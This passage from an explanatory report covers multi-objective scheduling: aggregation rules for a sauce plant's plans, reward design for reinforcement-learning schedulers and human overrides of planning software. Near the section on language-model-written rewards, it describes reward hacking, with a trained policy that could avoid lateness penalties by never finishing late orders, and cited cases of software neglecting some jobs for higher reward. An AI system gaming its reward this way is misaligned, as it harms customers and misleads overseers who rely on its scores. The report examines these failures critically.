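Weighted sums miss B because plans with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line on a chart of cost against lateness, and B lies on the worse side of the line that joins A and C. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) credits Das and Dennis (1997) with the general result that weighted sums miss every such plan. In a test in *SURF* (2026) on two curves that bulge in this direction, weighted sums found only the endpoints of each curve, while the Tchebycheff rule found 16 distinct points. De Weck and Willcox warn in engineering lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that even where weighted sums work, evenly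 spaced weights often produce plans bunched in one part of the front.

The Tchebycheff rule has faults too. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) notes that a Tchebycheff solution is certain to be Pareto-efficient if it is unique. If we added a plan D with scores of (6, 5), it would dominate B, but both would have a worst score of 6, so the software might return either unless it broke ties on the second-worst score. In the reinforcement learning tests in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), the Tchebycheff rule did much better than linear weights on this kind of front but still missed some solutions, partly because the software lost solutions it had already found.

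None of these tests used a factory's plans, so it is unknown how often a plant would miss a good compromise. It could happen, because a setup either takes place or doesn't, so the possible plans are scattered points. However, *Divide and Learn* (2026) reports strong results from plain weighted sums on standard routing and packing problems, though it acknowledges that they can miss compromises. A manager who suspects a missed compromise can cap lateness at 6 and minimise cost, which also selects B.

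B might not be the best choice anyway. If the plant used A and C in alternate weeks, cost and lateness would both average 5.5, which is better than B on both. B is worth choosing only if a single bad week does harm that a good week can't repair, such as leaving a supermarket shelf empty.

### Four rules for the same four plans

The table below shows the scores, from 0 to 10, that the finance department, the customers and the workers gave four plans for the sauce plant. Higher is now better, and all four plans are Pareto-efficient. Overtime at short notice keeps costs down and most deliveries punctual. Overtime that the planner announces a week ahead is easier on the workers but less flexible. Under the last plan, the plant makes tomato and mustard sauce in many short runs, which suits customers but requires a lot of cleaning.

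| Plan | Finance | Customers | Workers | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-notice overtime | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 160 |
| Announced overtime | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 | 4 | 192 |
| No overtime | 5 | 5 | 7 | 17 | 5 | 175 |
| Many short runs | 3 | 10 | 3 | 16 | 3 | 90 |

A weighted sum with equal weights selects short-notice overtime. It treats one point as the same gain or loss for every party, so finance's extra points make up for the workers' lost ones. If the workers had marked the plans out of 30, tripling every score, the sum would select the plan with no overtime. Adding 3 to all the workers' scores would not change the selection, because every plan's sum would rise by 3.

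The rule of protecting the worst-off party, which economists call maximin and associate with the philosopher John Rawls, selects the no-overtime plan because nobody scores below 5 under it. This rule compares levels, so it requires assuming that a worker at 4 is worse off than a customer at 5. Adding 3 to all the workers' scores would therefore change the result, because the workers would no longer be the worst-off party under announced overtime and the rule would select that plan.

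The Nash bargaining rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the parties' gains. It measures each gain from a fallback, the outcome if they fail to agree:

$$(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)(u_3-d_3)$$

Here $u$ is a party's score for the plan and $d$ is its score for the fallback. If the fallback is an idle line, worth 0 to everyone, the rule selects announced overtime. The rule doesn't require one party's points to be comparable with another's. Tripling all the workers' scores, including their score for the fallback, triples every product, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

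The rule does need a fallback, meaning what each party gets if they don't cooperate. *Distributed Algorithms for Complete and Partial Information Games on Interference Channels* (2016), which applies the rule to radio users, names the choice of fallback as a major issue. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) emphasises that every party ends up better off than it would be without cooperation. That is less reassuring for a party with a poor fallback, because the plan reflects the parties' existing bargaining power. If a union agreement guarantees normal shifts during any dispute, a fallback worth 3 to the workers, the rule selects no overtime. If the workers are instead agency staff who lose their jobs when they object, a fallback worth −5, it selects short-notice overtime.

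A strict priority order satisfies one party as far as possible and considers the next only to break ties. With customers first, it selects many short runs. It avoids comparing gains with losses by ignoring the losses of everyone lower in the order. A plan that raised the customers' score from 10 to 10.1 would be chosen even if the workers' score fell to zero. Korinek and Balwit mention that, in general, no single utility number can represent such preferences, although for a short list of plans a planner can imitate them by giving the parties very unequal weights.

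Fairness can also be a condition the plan must meet. Lee, Abate and colleagues (*Fair Coordination in Strategic Scheduling*, 2025) study job owners who each choose one of several identical machines. The researchers look for assignments in which no owner gains by switching machines and equally heavy jobs go to machines with equal loads, and they combine such conditions with the usual goal of a short makespan. These conditions concern fairness between jobs, so they would not help the sauce plant weigh a late pallet against a worker's evening.

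### Harsanyi's theorem about weighted sums

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, gave the best-known argument for adding up. His aggregation theorem, which Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out in full, concerns lotteries, meaning plans whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. It has three assumptions:

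- Each party ranks lotteries by expected utility. Its preferences satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, so a utility number for each outcome exists and the party prefers the lottery with the higher average.
- An observer who ranks the lotteries on behalf of everyone satisfies the same axioms.
- The observer respects unanimity. If every party is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If at least one party prefers the first and none prefers the second, the observer prefers the first.

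The observer's ranking of any lottery $p$ must then follow a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, in which $b$ is a constant and every weight $a_i$ can be positive:

$$W(p)=a_1U_1(p)+\dots+a_nU_n(p)+b$$

The theorem is consistent with the example of plan B because it adds up utilities, whereas the example added up raw scores. If each party's displeasure grows with the square of its score, equal weights give a total of 50.5 for each of A and C but only 36 for B, so the weighted sum selects B. If the raw scores already measure displeasure correctly, both parties would prefer a coin toss between A and C, with an expected score of 5.5, to a certain 6 under B. A manager who still insists on B, perhaps because either result of the toss would favor one party, violates the unanimity assumption.

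The theorem shows that weights exist but not what they should be. They change with the scale of each party's utility, and they may not be unique even when the scales are fixed. If two parties have identical utilities, for example, only their combined weight matters.

Amartya Sen, another economist, raised the deeper objection that a sum of utilities need not be a sum of people's welfare. Suppose a worker would rather toss a coin between two late evenings and none than work one late evening for certain. The worker's utilities reflect this attitude to risk, but they may not measure how much the worker minds late evenings, which a sum of welfare would have to include. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They agree that these utilities might not measure strength of feeling, but think further assumptions could give them that meaning.

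The parties must also agree on the probabilities. Mongin proved in 1995 that if two parties want different things but rank at least one pair of plans alike, no observer can satisfy the corresponding conditions unless their probabilities are identical. The conditions would therefore fail for such parties if, for example, the sales staff put the chance of a rush order at 60% and finance put it at 20%. Unanimity is a poor guide when probabilities differ anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two men who both want a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Similarly, the sauce company and the supermarket might both welcome a contract with bonuses for punctual weeks and penalties for late ones, because each expects to receive more than it pays.

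### Arrow's theorem about rankings

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, first published in 1950, starts with less information. Each party only ranks the plans, and a rule turns those rankings into one combined ranking. Arrow asked for five properties:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- The combined ranking is complete and consistent, so if it places X above Y and Y above Z, it places X above Z.
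- If every party prefers X to Y, the combined ranking places X above Y.
- The combined order of X and Y depends only on how the parties rank those two plans.
- There is no dictator, meaning a party whose every strict preference prevails whatever the others want.

With three or more plans, no rule has all five properties. Majority voting fails on consistency, as the sauce plant's table shows. Finance and the customers prefer short-notice overtime to announced overtime. Finance and the workers prefer announced overtime to many short runs. The customers and the workers prefer many short runs to short-notice overtime. Each plan loses to another by two votes to one, so the winner depends on the order of the votes. The theorem also applies to one planner who ranks plans separately by cost, lateness and overtime, then tries to merge the three rankings.

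The impossibility result covers only rules that use nothing but rankings, so it doesn't show that combining goals is hopeless. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising escape is to use more information, including comparisons between people. The weighted sum does this by comparing parties' gains and losses, and maximin does it by comparing how well off they are. Knowing how strongly each party feels is not enough without some comparison between parties. The Nash rule makes no such comparison and gives up the fourth property instead. When the workers' fallback rose from 0 to 3, the rule reversed its order of announced overtime and no overtime, although nobody's opinion of either plan had changed. A strict priority order makes its first party a dictator.

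A plant can also avoid the problem if its disagreements have a simple pattern. If the plan for many short runs is removed, the other three can be ordered by how much overtime disrupts the workers' evenings, and each party likes a plan less the further it is from that party's favourite in that order. Majority voting is then consistent, and it selects short-notice overtime because finance and the customers outvote the workers every time.

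### Weights as a matter of estimation

Some researchers propose calculating the combined objective from data about people. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (2023) divides this into three steps: identify the values that matter in a setting, estimate how each person ranks them, and aggregate those rankings into a consensus. At the sauce plant, an analyst might list punctuality, rest and low stock as the relevant values, then estimate each party's priorities from its past choices and the reasons it gave for them. The paper describes such evidence as preferable to questionnaires, which often produce hypothetical answers that don't match behaviour.

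The third step can then be a calculation. A utilitarian version finds the consensus closest to the majority, and an egalitarian version finds the consensus with the smallest distance to the person furthest from it. Lera-Leri and colleagues, whose work the paper reviews, developed a method that computes a consensus for any such principle and tested it on answers to the European Value Survey.

There is a good case for setting weights through a documented procedure. A planner may otherwise leave every weight in a formula at 1 without much thought. A documented procedure gives the same answer each time, and people who dislike the answer can check whether the fault lies in the list of values, the estimates or the final calculation. More facts may also leave less room for argument. Harsanyi held that the amount of factual information available determines whether weights have an objective basis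 or depend on value judgements.

But the calculation needs an ethical principle as an input, and in the sauce plant's table, one set of perfectly known preferences gives four different answers depending on the principle. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* acknowledges that people may disagree about the principle, and that a single consensus may represent nobody when opinions form separate clusters. Under its proposed framework, stakeholders reflect, deliberate and help adjust each step. Its claim that deliberation would improve the estimates is reasonable, but the paper doesn't test the framework as a whole.

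Parties may also misreport what they want once they know how the plant will use their answers. Under maximin, finance could claim that no overtime is worth 3 to it instead of 5. The rule would then switch to announced overtime, which finance truly values at 8. According to the paper, one false report can greatly change an egalitarian consensus. Voting has the same problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule always picks a single winner from the parties' rankings, has at least three possible winners and has no dictator, someone will have a reason to lie in some situation.

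### Who counts as a principal

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment is fundamentally a question of governance. He places failures on three axes. The objectives axis concerns how well the formula captures what the system's principals (the people it acts for) want. The information axis concerns whether people can observe and check what the system does. The principals axis concerns whose interests count, including those of people who are affected by the system but had no part in building or running it. Progress on one axis doesn't guarantee progress on the others, so a system with an accurate formula and full transparency can still serve one group at another's expense.

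The sauce plant's table supports this argument. Without the workers' column, short-notice overtime has the highest sum, minimum and product, so the three rules that previously disagreed all select it. Only strict priority for customers selects a different plan. Deciding whose preferences to include can therefore matter more than choosing the rule. The table never included the maintenance team, and no estimate of the other parties' preferences would reveal that omission.

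LaCroix therefore proposes institutional remedies. Regulators and review boards can limit what a system may optimise, audits and reporting duties can spread information, and consultation or formal representation can bring in more principals. A rival proposal is that people who disagree about values could agree on a fair procedure. LaCroix replies that such a procedure may reduce conflict over authority, but the formula can still rest on a poor proxy, and people with more expertise or power will still have more influence over it.

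The argument is conceptual and comes with no evidence that plants with better representation make better plans. Representation also doesn't remove the need for a combination rule. A committee of finance staff, customers and workers would still have to choose from the four plans, and voting on them in pairs would produce the cycle described above. LaCroix himself expects alignment to be easier for narrow systems with clear objectives and few principals. A weekly scheduler for one bottling line fits that description better than a general-purpose chatbot, so the estimation approach is more workable there than his general argument might suggest.

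### The owner's right to set priorities

The sauce company's owner might reply that choosing the weights is the owner's job, because the owner bears the losses, customers can buy elsewhere, and workers have contracts. On this view, the company may put cost ahead of punctuality, just as it may decide whether to make mustard.

Korinek and Balwit strengthen this reply by arguing that society has no complete ranking of possible choices. People may agree that A is better than both B and C but never agree on how B compares with C. A system is socially aligned if it respects the comparisons that people generally agree on. Where there is no such agreement, society often accepts that companies decide, and open societies value that freedom for its own sake. A company's system can seriously harm competitors and still be aligned with society's norms, provided that it obeys the law and the competition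 benefits consumers.

Rights fit into a production formula as constraints, because they protect particular interests and leave other choices open. The law might require allergen controls and a rest period between shifts, and the owner would then choose the weights within those limits.

The reply's scope depends on what Korinek and Balwit call externalities, effects on people who have neither agreed to them nor been compensated. A schedule change may be an externality for a worker who learns at noon that the shift now ends at ten and who has no other employer nearby, but arguably not for one who accepts paid overtime on a week's notice. Korinek and Balwit also warn that existing norms may not cover harms that new AI capabilities make possible. Software that revises the schedule every hour could disrupt workers' evenings daily, more often than a planner who draws up one schedule a week could,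 and a law that limits total hours but doesn't require notice would allow it.

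## Simulation experiments on the design of reward functions

Software that revises a schedule every hour has to decide quickly. A conventional optimiser searches for a new plan whenever something changes, and a long search may finish too late to be useful. Reinforcement learning does most of the calculation in advance, during training. Mayerhoff and Schmidt (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for autonomous production planning and control*, cite one trained system that produced a plan in 84 seconds, while a comparable search method took three hours. The reward function used in training influences every later decision, so researchers have compared different reward functions in simulations.

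### How software learns to run a simulated plant

Training usually takes place in a simulated plant, because trial and error on a real line would ruin orders. At each decision point, the software receives the state, a set of numbers describing the plant, such as which machines are busy and when each order is due. It then picks an action, such as which job to start next, and the simulator works out the consequences and returns a reward. The software's rule for choosing an action in each state, called its policy, starts out mostly random. Training gradually makes the policy favour actions that lead to a high total reward. The plant can then use the trained policy without a new search.

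Suppose the sauce plant trains software to choose the next order. A 16-hour day is starting, and the line is ready for tomato sauce. A tomato order needs eight hours of filling and is due tomorrow evening. A mustard order needs four hours of filling and is due in eight hours. Switching sauces takes four hours of cleaning.

| | Tomato first | Mustard first |
|---|---|---|
| Hours 1–4 | Fill tomato | Clean |
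| Hours 5–8 | Fill tomato | Fill mustard |
| Hours 9–12 | Clean | Clean |
| Hours 13–16 | Fill mustard | Fill tomato |
| Hours of filling | 12 | 8 |
| Lateness of mustard | 8 hours | none |

If the software earns one point per hour of filling, which rewards utilisation, it learns to start with tomato. If it instead loses a point for each hour an order is late, it learns to start with mustard. The tomato order is on time either way, because the line can finish it the next morning.

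A designer could combine the two rewards by giving one point per hour of filling and deducting $k$ points per hour of lateness. Starting with tomato then earns $12-8k$ points and starting with mustard earns 8, so starting with tomato scores higher only when $k$ is below 0.5.

Reinforcement learning usually also discounts later rewards. With $k$ at 1 and no discount, starting with mustard scores 8 points and starting with tomato scores 4. Starting with mustard still scores higher if each hour's points count 5% less than the previous hour's. At 10%, starting with tomato scores higher, because it earns points immediately and the penalties begin only in the ninth hour. The discount here determines whether the mustard customer waits, although an engineer may choose it to make training run smoothly.

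### 117 reward functions for one shop floor

Wegmann, Gruenhag and colleagues (2025) give the fullest comparison for a production task, in *Optimizing Production Planning and Control*. In April 2025 they searched for open-access papers on reward design in production and found 357 documents. They narrowed these to 63 by title and abstract, and judged 12 of those relevant. Several of the 12 discussed individual design choices or compared a few reward functions, but none combined a full list of choices with a procedure and experiments.

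Wegmann and colleagues then compiled such a list from the literature. It contains eight design principles with 21 options, which they call parameters.

| Design principle | Options |
|---|---|
| Indicators to reward | For single orders, for machines, for the whole plant, or combined |
| Timing | After every action, less often (such as at the end of a run), or both |
| Type of function | Continuous or in steps |
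| Shape of curve | Exponential or polynomial |
| Range of values | Positive, negative or both |
| Normalisation to a common scale | Yes or no |
| Illegal actions | Penalise them, restrict the available actions, or mask illegal ones |
| Penalty for missed targets | Yes or no |

Choosing one option from each row gives 1,728 combinations. Some are duplicates because a step function has no curve, but each combination does not fix the exact formula. Testing them all would take too long, so Wegmann and colleagues recommend changing one principle at a time. The designer starts with a simple reward function, trains the software on versions that differ in one principle, and keeps the best version before moving to the next principle.

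They tried this procedure on data from a company that builds special-purpose machines. Each machine occupies floor space while workers install and commission it. The floor has 24 fields in six modules, and an order needs one, two or four fields. The software takes the orders in turn and gives each a place and a start date. The company mainly wanted to cut waiting time, the gap between a machine's arrival on the floor and the start of work on it. It also wanted to deliver more orders on time.

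Each training run used 30 orders drawn from a database of 10,971. For testing, the researchers took five sets of 30 consecutive orders from 2014 to 2021 and scheduled every set ten times with each trained policy. They tested 117 reward functions.

The first few reward functions used only waiting time, $w$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The starting function gave 1 point for no wait, 0.5 for a wait of up to 0.3 and 0 for a longer one. The alternatives were a straight line, $1-w$, a square, $(1-w)^2$, and an exponential curve, $2^{1-w}-1$. The square did best, though all four results were close.

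| | Mean waiting time | Orders on time |
|---|---|---|
| Worst values among the reported functions | 42.3 days | 13.5% |
| Starting function | 16.3 days | 42.7% |
| Square | about 16 days | about 48% |
| Best function, a cube | 12.8 days | 49.5% |

Adding a reward at the end of each run made the square perform worse, and rewarding the software only at the end was worse still. A single score for 30 placements makes it hard to tell which ones were bad. Widening the reward range from 0 to 1 to 0 to 16 also hurt performance, and heavy penalties for illegal placements hurt it considerably. The simulator rejected illegal placements and made the software choose again, so the penalties weren't needed here to keep the schedule feasible.

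The function with the best on-time rate did not include due dates. This makes sense because the time needed to work on an order doesn't depend on the schedule, so starting it sooner finishes it sooner. Waiting time was therefore a useful proxy for punctuality on this shop floor. Even so, about half the orders were late. The published comparison covers only reward functions, not the company's planners or a simple scheduling rule, so it doesn't show whether 49.5% is a good result.

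The gap between the best and worst functions is large enough to show that reward design matters here. The smaller gains are less certain. Wegmann and colleagues chose the best of 117 candidates using the same five test sets on which they report its performance, which tends to overstate that performance. They also don't report how much the results change when the software trains again on the same reward. The winning formula cubes one minus the *mean* waiting time, whereas the squared function used each order's own waiting time, so the improvement may come from the averaging as well as the steeper curve.

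Wegmann and colleagues acknowledge that changing one factor at a time may miss the best combination. For example, a reward at the end of each run might work better with a curve they had already discarded. They also changed the information in the state to match the indicators being rewarded, so comparisons between rewarding waiting time and rewarding punctuality varied both the reward and the state information.

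The shape of the curve can affect how fairly the software treats customers. Suppose one order waits 0 and another waits 0.6. The square gives them 1 and 0.16 points, a total of 1.16. If both wait 0.3, they get 0.49 each, a total of 0.98. The square therefore favours making one customer wait twice as long so that the other doesn't wait at all, while the straight line gives 1.4 in both cases. Mean waiting time is also the same in both cases, so it would not show whether the trained software treats some customers this way.

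Wegmann and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of reward functions in the semiconductor industry, a 2021 study of production control by Kuhnle and colleagues that mainly contrasted frequent rewards with infrequent ones. They also cite Kuhnle's 2020 dissertation on order dispatching as early evidence that exponential rewards could suit training methods that improve a policy through small, gradient-based steps. Wegmann and colleagues used a method of this type, but the square reward beat the exponential one. This is weak evidence against Kuhnle because their exponential curve was quite flat. At a wait of 0.3, it gives 0.62 points, between the straight line's 0.70 and the square's 0.49. The steepness of a curve may therefore matter more than its type.

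### Reward design and industrial use in the wider literature

The reward functions in most published studies focus on time. Mayerhoff and Schmidt reviewed 196 studies from 2018 to 2024 and found makespan in 92 reward formulations, 59 of which had no other objective. Forty-nine case studies rewarded low tardiness. Machine utilisation appeared 19 times, usually as one term among several, and production and stock costs were rarely the main objective. The few remaining objectives were energy use, safety and robustness.

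Of the 93 approaches with several objectives, 81% combined them mainly through weighted sums, which have the weaknesses described in the previous section. The others satisfied objectives in a fixed order, looked for Pareto-efficient solutions, or built the compromise into the problem less explicitly. None of the reviewed studies learned its reward function from repeated human feedback or inferred it from people's behaviour. Experts in the production process wrote the rewards.

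Mayerhoff and Schmidt distinguish the part of a reward that sets priorities from reward shaping, which adds hints to speed up learning without changing those priorities. At the sauce plant, a penalty for lateness expresses a priority, while a small bonus for starting an urgent order is a hint. Many studies use both without reporting them separately, so a manager who reads the reward formula can't tell which numbers represent the company's wishes and which an engineer added to help training. Mayerhoff and Schmidt recommend reporting objectives, weights and hints separately and testing how sensitive the results are to each.

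Hints can also change behaviour in unintended ways. *Reinforcement Learning in Production Planning and Control* (Farwick and Schwede, 2025) reviews 20 papers on scheduling and on order release, the decision about when a job enters the plant. Rewards after every decision speed up learning, but they can favour immediate machine utilisation over later punctuality, as in the tomato and mustard example. Rewards at the end of a run fit long-term goals better but give the software less to learn from. Frequent rewards clearly worked better in the floor-space experiment, but its software placed orders one by one and could observe the resulting wait immediately. In other tasks, the effects of a decision take longer to appear.

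Farwick and Schwede describe two cases in which software learned behaviour that its designers did not want. In a 2024 study by Steinbacher and colleagues, the software consistently favoured one of two product types because that type brought rewards more often, which left the plant unevenly used. In a 2020 study by Altenmüller and colleagues, the software earned high rewards by completing as many early jobs as possible while neglecting later ones, so a few orders were extremely delayed. Both rewards measured something useful but gave too little weight to the orders or products that lost out. Farwick and Schwede found little theory to help designers avoid such results, and most design choices rested on rules of thumb.

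Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated factories. Mayerhoff and Schmidt classify about 87% of the studies as simulations with synthetic data and about 10% as simulations with real industrial data. About 3% connected the trained software to physical test equipment. None reported software controlling a live production system continuously over a sustained period. Farwick and Schwede warn that many simulations are too simple for their results to transfer reliably.

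A real plant may still have used reinforcement learning continuously. In *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*, Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026) cite a 2024 report of reinforcement learning in production that the larger review either missed or classified differently. Companies may also use such systems without publishing the results.

### Reward functions written by language models

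Trying out reward functions by hand is laborious, so some researchers use a large language model, the kind of AI system that powers chatbots, to write them. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The researchers give the model a description of the task and a simplified version of the simulator's code. The model writes several candidate reward functions as code, and a separate program trains a policy on each. The program selects the best-performing policy and returns its results to the model, which revises the reward function for another round.

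Newer methods mostly improve the search. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2026) organises earlier attempts as a tree so that the model can make better use of them. *R^2E* (2026) divides 16 candidates per round among several roles, first favouring new ideas and then shifting towards refining and combining the best ones. Its tests cover 14 simulated robot tasks, such as moving around and handling objects with two hands. Success is much more clearly defined in these tasks than in a week's production.

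There is little evidence from manufacturing. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt assess nine studies up to August 2026 that they consider relevant to manufacturing, though they don't claim to have found every one. Eight used only simulation, and the ninth used small tabletop robots on a task outside manufacturing. None of the nine uses a language model to write reward functions, so they can't show whether language models do this well for factories. One 2025 scheduling study uses a language model to draw lessons from simulated schedules and then choose the next action based on them. Another uses one to interpret the state of the plant for software trained to balance makespan against carbon emissions.

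The closest physical test that Bahrpeyma and Reichelt discuss is LAMARL, a 2025 system in which a language model wrote both a reward function and an initial policy for robots that assemble into shapes. Its developers reported that training used data much more efficiently, and they tested the system both in simulation and on real robots. But a target shape is easy to check, whereas judging a week of production means weighing the conflicting needs of customers, workers and machines.

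Bahrpeyma and Reichelt expect little benefit from a language model when a clear numerical measure such as makespan or tardiness already exists. They think one is more useful when people can describe what they want more easily than they can write it as a formula. A language model could help the sauce planner put "don't surprise the evening shift" into code, but she would still have to think to mention the evening shift.

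They also warn that software in training can exploit loopholes in reward code written by a language model. Suppose the sauce planner asks for as few late orders as possible, and the model writes code that deducts points when a late order is finished. The software being trained could then avoid the penalty by never finishing an order that is already late. The code would look reasonable to a planner who did not think of this case. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt note that the risk is greater when several programs share a reward, because it is harder to trace the result to one program's decisions. They regard checking such rewards against the whole system's goal as an unsolved problem.

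Automatic selection may not catch the loophole either. If the program ranks candidates by the average lateness of *finished* orders, the policy that abandons late orders scores very well. Another method, Text2Reward, lets people without technical expertise watch the trained behaviour and describe what is wrong in ordinary language. A planner who saw the abandoned mustard order would probably object at once, even if she had never thought to state a rule about finishing orders.

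### Goals missing from both the reward and the indicators

Simulations are well suited to isolating the effect of an objective because the plant, the orders and the training method can stay the same while only the reward function changes. This is almost impossible in a working factory. Researchers can also try dozens of bad reward functions without delaying real deliveries. The floor-space experiment isolates the effect of the reward function in its comparisons of different curves for waiting time, but does so less well where the state also changed.

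A simulation can reveal a goal missing from the reward if the researchers measure that goal anyway. Altenmüller and colleagues' software earned high rewards, but its schedules showed extreme delays for a few orders, which average throughput alone would have hidden. Recording the longest delay, the amount of late-night work and the number of last-minute changes takes little effort, even if none of them is part of the reward.

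If both the reward and the indicators omit a goal, the results can't show that anything is missing. Formal models show how an optimiser can sacrifice an unlisted goal while its score rises, and a simulation that omits the same goal would report that outcome as a success. The floor-space experiment measured waiting time and punctuality. If its best schedule had given the installation crew three quiet weeks followed by a month of weekend work, neither measure would have shown the problem.

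Comparing the software with human planners raises the same difficulty. Mayerhoff and Schmidt cite a study in which reinforcement learning reduced total costs by 5% compared with experienced planners' past decisions. That could be a real improvement, but if the planners had spent part of that 5% on something the cost formula left out, such as keeping a promise to a regular customer, their judgement would look like waste in the comparison.

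Some goals are missing because the simulator cannot represent them. Mayerhoff and Schmidt call for models to include workers' skills, fatigue and shift schedules. At the sauce plant, a simulated filling machine whose seals never wear out will run perfectly without the maintenance team's two hours a week. A policy that skips the service would then score better in every test, and simulating more weeks would only make the result look more reliable. To correct this, the modeller would have to add seal wear to the simulator, based on information from the maintenance team or records of real breakdowns.

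## Overrides and field experiments in operating systems

People in a real plant can change what scheduling software proposes, but simulations usually leave them out. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (2026) describes this difference for a plant that coats products with coloured powder. If the machine that handles blue products in the next step breaks down, human controllers stop the powder stations from coating more of them. The simulation did not include these controllers, so the paper argues that a fair test would compare new scheduling software with the combination of existing rules and human operators.

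An override is a human change to a decision that the software proposed. Overrides are attractive evidence about unwritten goals because people already make them in their work and a plant can log them easily. But some overrides are mistakes. The sauce planner trims every weekly plan by two hours so that the maintenance team can service the filling machine. She has also brought the mustard run forward three weeks in a row because of a shortage in March that nobody expects to happen again. Both changes appear in the log as changed start times.

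### Telling a missing goal from a mistake

There are more than two possible explanations for an override, and each predicts something different in the data.

| Why the planner changed the plan | Example | Data that would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The software lacked a fact | A supplier phoned to say that the tomatoes would be late | The changes stop once someone enters such facts in time |
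| The formula lacked a goal | The plan left no time for maintenance | The changes recur in similar conditions and improve something outside the score |
| Her incentives differ from the company's | Her bonus depends on late pallets but not on stock | The changes shift when the bonus does |
| She misjudged the situation | She is still reacting to the shortage in March | Outcomes are as good or better without the changes |
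| She distrusts the software | After one bad plan, she rewrites the next five | The changes grow after the software makes an error |

Overrides caused by distrust can be hard to recognise in a log. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* summarises two laboratory experiments and a field study with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was changing its forecasting system. Managers reacted more strongly to errors when an AI system made them, and made larger adjustments when the AI system performed badly. Many overrides soon after a plant installs new software may therefore be poor evidence of the plant's goals.

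The simplest way to learn more about an override is to ask for the reason when it happens, but asking can also change what people do. *Marrying math and mind* (Azani, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people work with planning systems, describes a forecasting experiment by Goodwin (2000). Forecasters made more use of the software's suggestions if they had to enter a reason for each change, or first had to say whether they wanted to make one. Requiring a reason might therefore deter careless changes, but it might also deter a planner who is right and can't explain why.

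The outcomes of overrides are harder to interpret than the reasons for them. The sauce planner changes the plan when she expects trouble. Suppose that 30 pallets are late in an average week when she does, and 10 in a week when she doesn't. Her overrides appear to triple the lateness, but 50 pallets might have been late in those weeks without them.

The company could find out by letting her propose changes as usual and tossing a coin to decide whether each one goes ahead. The weeks in the two groups would be equally troubled on average, so any lasting difference between them would be the effect of her changes. This is a randomised field experiment, in which chance decides who or what gets which treatment during real operations.

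Such an experiment blocks some changes that would have helped. Changes that protect customers with allergies should not be blocked at random. The experiment also needs many decisions, and a plant that draws up one plan a week makes only about fifty a year. This may be why the large experiments come from shops and warehouses, where staff make thousands of similar decisions.

### Store managers who ordered early

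The best-known study of overrides as evidence of a missing goal is *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010). It examined a supermarket chain whose software advised store managers on what to order and when, using only records of orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 item-store combinations in five stores. Managers consistently ordered earlier than the software advised, moving orders from peak days to quieter ones.

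The researchers then found that whether managers moved a product depended on its case size relative to average demand, its shelf space, the variety of products, the uncertainty of demand, and errors in the system's seasonal adjustments. Carelessness would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Van Donselaar and colleagues inferred that managers were accounting for the cost of handling goods inside the store and the extra sales from having products in stock more often, both of which the system ignored.

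Software can score a manager's change to a delivery schedule as a loss even when the change saves the store money. In an invented example, a store receives 200 cases on Tuesday and 600 on Friday, and its staff can shelve 400 a day without overtime. The manager moves 200 cases of slow-selling goods from Friday's delivery to Tuesday's. If holding a case costs 5 cents a day, the three extra days of stock cost €30. If the move also saves ten hours of overtime at €20 an hour, the store is €170 better off. A formula that includes the cost of holding stock but not of shelving it would score the move as a €30 loss.

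The researchers next built a method that adjusts the software's advice by learning from the managers' decisions. It balanced the handling workload better than the managers did, with a similar amount of stock. The method follows management coefficients theory, which holds that managers' decisions are sensible on average but erratic from day to day, so a rule fitted to those decisions can outperform the managers. On this view, the overrides reflect both a goal the software lacked and the managers' mistakes in pursuing it.

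The result is good evidence that software can serve the inferred goal of a balanced workload without building up stock. It is weaker evidence that the managers wanted a balanced workload, because the researchers had already concluded that they did. In a 2007 draft, van Donselaar and colleagues state more bluntly that managers "add value", but it would take an experiment to measure how much money the early orders made or saved.

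Other researchers have seen similar behaviour and drawn the opposite conclusion. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports a field experiment on automatic ordering in stores, in which managers put off orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none. The paper treats this as non-compliance that may stem from behavioural biases. But managers might equally rush an order to avoid a busy delivery day. Deciding between these explanations would require checking whether the early orders fall on quiet days and involve goods that take a lot of handling.

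Even detailed records may leave the question open. *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* (2023) concerns Ontario's public liquor retailer, where 634 store managers control their own stock orders. The researchers estimated the costs that would make each manager's orders sensible, an approach related to learning weights from past plans. These costs differed widely between managers. When the researchers removed the differences specific to individual managers and recalculated the orders, the time between orders grew by 6 days and stock fell by 21% relative to sales, while shelves ran empty about as often as before.

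If those differences are only the managers' "biased perception", in the paper's words, they cost the chain a substantial amount of money. If they are real, because one store has a cramped back room or an unreliable supplier, the recalculated orders would ignore costs that fall on someone in the store. The ordering data fit both explanations. Visiting the back room might settle some cases more cheaply than building a better statistical model.

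### Overrides in factories

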